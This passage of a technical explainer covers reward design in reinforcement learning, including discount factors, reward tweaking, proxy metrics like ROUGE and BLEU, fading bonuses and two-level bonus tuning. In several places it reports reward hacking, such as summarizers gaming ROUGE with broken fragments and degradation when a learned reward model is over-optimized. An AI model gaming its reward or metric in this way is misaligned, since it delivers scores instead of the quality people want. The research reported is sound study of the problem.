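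(γ₀ − γ)/(2γ) × V(s)²

where V(s) is the estimated value of state s. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.05 V(s)², which discourages large estimates based on little evidence. In small grids, an ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well, so planning less far ahead is not the only way to get this benefit. In simulated robot tasks, scored on undiscounted reward, γ ≈ 0.99 was best after 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values generally did better with less.

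Sources disagree about whether a lower discount factor helps when the data cover some states poorly. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a bound that favors a lower discount factor when coverage is poor. Amit and colleagues found that lowering it helped less when the data were uneven, because the penalty is small for rarely visited states and zero for unvisited ones. Both can be right, since the bound concerns the worst case while the experiments average over random tasks, but a practitioner with uneven data would have to test several discount factors.

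One can also keep the low discount factor and correct the reward. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Maximizing the Total Reward via Reward Tweaking*, prove that for any discount factor, some substitute reward has the same optimal policy as the undiscounted total. To each step's reward, they add 1 − γ times the best total still available from the next step onwards. In the ten-step example with γ = 0.9, each waiting step earns a bonus of 0.2. The discounted bonuses sum to 1.30, and the final reward's discounted value of 0.70 brings the total to 2, so waiting is best again.

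This construction requires knowing the optimal values, and Tessler and Mannor acknowledge that computing it is hardly easier than solving the original problem. Their practical method learns a substitute reward that ranks past episodes by their true total reward, and they report better undiscounted returns on a simulated hopping robot. A simpler correction is to raise the discount factor during training, as OpenAI did for its Dota-playing system.

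### When the original measure is a stand-in

Preserving the optimum helps little if the original objective doesn't measure what people want. The best-known cases are in text generation. Developers scored translations with BLEU and summaries with ROUGE, both of which count words and phrases shared with a human-written reference. But they trained their models with cross-entropy, which rewards predicting each next word of the reference. In the mid-2010s, several groups used reinforcement learning to train on these scores directly.

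Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a translation model with cross-entropy and then refined it by adding a reward based on a sentence-level score similar to BLEU. On English-to-French translation, the refinement raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6. They noted that the raters saw only 500 sentences and that the BLEU gain may have been too small for them to notice. This is therefore weak evidence that the reward failed, but the ratings give no sign that it helped.

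Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) found a clearer conflict in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. Human raters scored the summaries of news articles from 1 to 10:

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE score but the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, broken-off sentences. Such fragments can still share words with the reference. Training on both ROUGE and cross-entropy gave a lower ROUGE score but the best human ratings, because cross-entropy kept the output close to human-written text. A KL penalty has a similar effect in current language-model training.

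Later work replaced word overlap with learned rewards. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries. As they selected summaries more strongly for ROUGE, human-rated quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they selected for the learned reward. But the learned reward was also a stand-in for human judgment, and training too hard on it made the summaries worse.

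In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2020) questioned whether the earlier BLEU gains came from the reward. A constant reward, which carries no information about quality, produced similar gains. They suggested that training had mainly sharpened the output distribution, which can also happen with reasoning models.

These results are a reason to define the original objective more carefully, but they don't show that moving a correct optimum is harmless. If human judgement is the original objective, cross-entropy, ROUGE and their mixture are all substitutes for it, and the mixture was the best of the three. The argument is weaker for mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Even there, users may want more than correctness, and DeepSeek accepted slightly worse coding results to keep the reasoning in a single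 language.

### Bonuses that fade

A designer can use a risky bonus early in training and remove it later. On the four-square track, suppose the bonus for a step right between squares is 3w, where the weight w starts at 1 and gradually falls to 0. One step right and one back earn 3w − 2 points in total, so without discounting, shuttling back and forth gains points while w is above 2/3 and loses points once w falls below it. The original optimum therefore returns well before the bonus disappears, although the agent still has to unlearn the shuttling.

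*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes curiosity bonuses as often effective but open to reward hacking. These bonuses are natural candidates for fading. Fading removes the conflict with the original reward by the end of training, but it doesn't undo the effects of earlier training.

The speed of fading can decide the result. In Wang's household tasks, only the faster schedule avoided a collapse. Annealed smoothing carries a similar risk. The relation between how fast a reward changes and how stably the agent learns is an unresolved problem, according to Bahrpeyma.

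### Tuning the bonus against the original reward

Two-level methods use the original reward to tune the weight of a bonus. The inner level trains a policy on the combined reward, and the outer level evaluates that policy on the original reward alone and adjusts the weight. These methods address the optimal-reward problem with gradients instead of a search through thousands of candidates. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents an early method of this kind, which adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime.

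A one-parameter example shows how the gradient works. Let the original objective be −(θ − 1)², which is highest at θ = 1, and let a misleading bonus be −w(θ − 3)². The inner level settles at

θ = (1 + 3w)/(1 + w)

With w = 1, this gives θ = 2 and an original score of −1. At that point, θ increases with w at a rate of 0.5, and the original score changes with θ at a rate of −2. The original score therefore changes with w at a rate of 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so the outer level lowers w. At w = 0.5, the score improves to −0.44. If the inner learner always found the optimum, w = 0 would be best here, so a positive weight is worth keeping only if the learner falls short without the bonus.

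Gupta and colleagues apply this to neural networks. Their combined reward can weight the bonus differently in every state. The outer level also penalises a high discount factor. This favours a short reward horizon, because a reward that works with a low discount factor gives useful feedback quickly.

They tested good and bad bonuses on cart-pole, where the score is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. The good bonus rewarded actions that matched an effective policy, and the bad one rewarded actions that matched a poor policy:

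| Method | Good bonus | Bad bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus added directly | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| Two-level tuning | 487.2 | 475.5 |
| Potential-based version | 9.0 | 500.0 |

Two-level tuning lost about 12 points when the bonus was good and prevented a loss of about 466 when it was bad, so it is a good choice for someone who doesn't know whether their bonus is good. In a grid with a misleading reward of 50 for entering the central square, the method learned to turn that reward into a penalty.

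The potential-based results don't contradict the invariance theorem, because their bonuses depended on actions and the theorem covers only potentials that depend on states alone. If every good action has a potential of 1 and γ is 0.99, an agent that always acts well receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at each step. An agent that switches from a bad action to a good one receives 0.99, so the bonus rewards the switch rather than the good action itself. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan showed that an agent with action-dependent potentials has to add them back before choosing an action.

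Two-level tuning also needs some success on the original reward. The outer gradient includes the ordinary policy gradient for that reward, which is estimated from sampled episodes. If no episode reaches the goal, the estimate is zero and gives no information about whether the bonus helps. Gupta and colleagues begin with a warm-up period in which the agent trains on the plain sum of the original reward and the bonus, so a good bonus can produce the first successes. If a bad bonus prevents them, the weights stay at their initial values.
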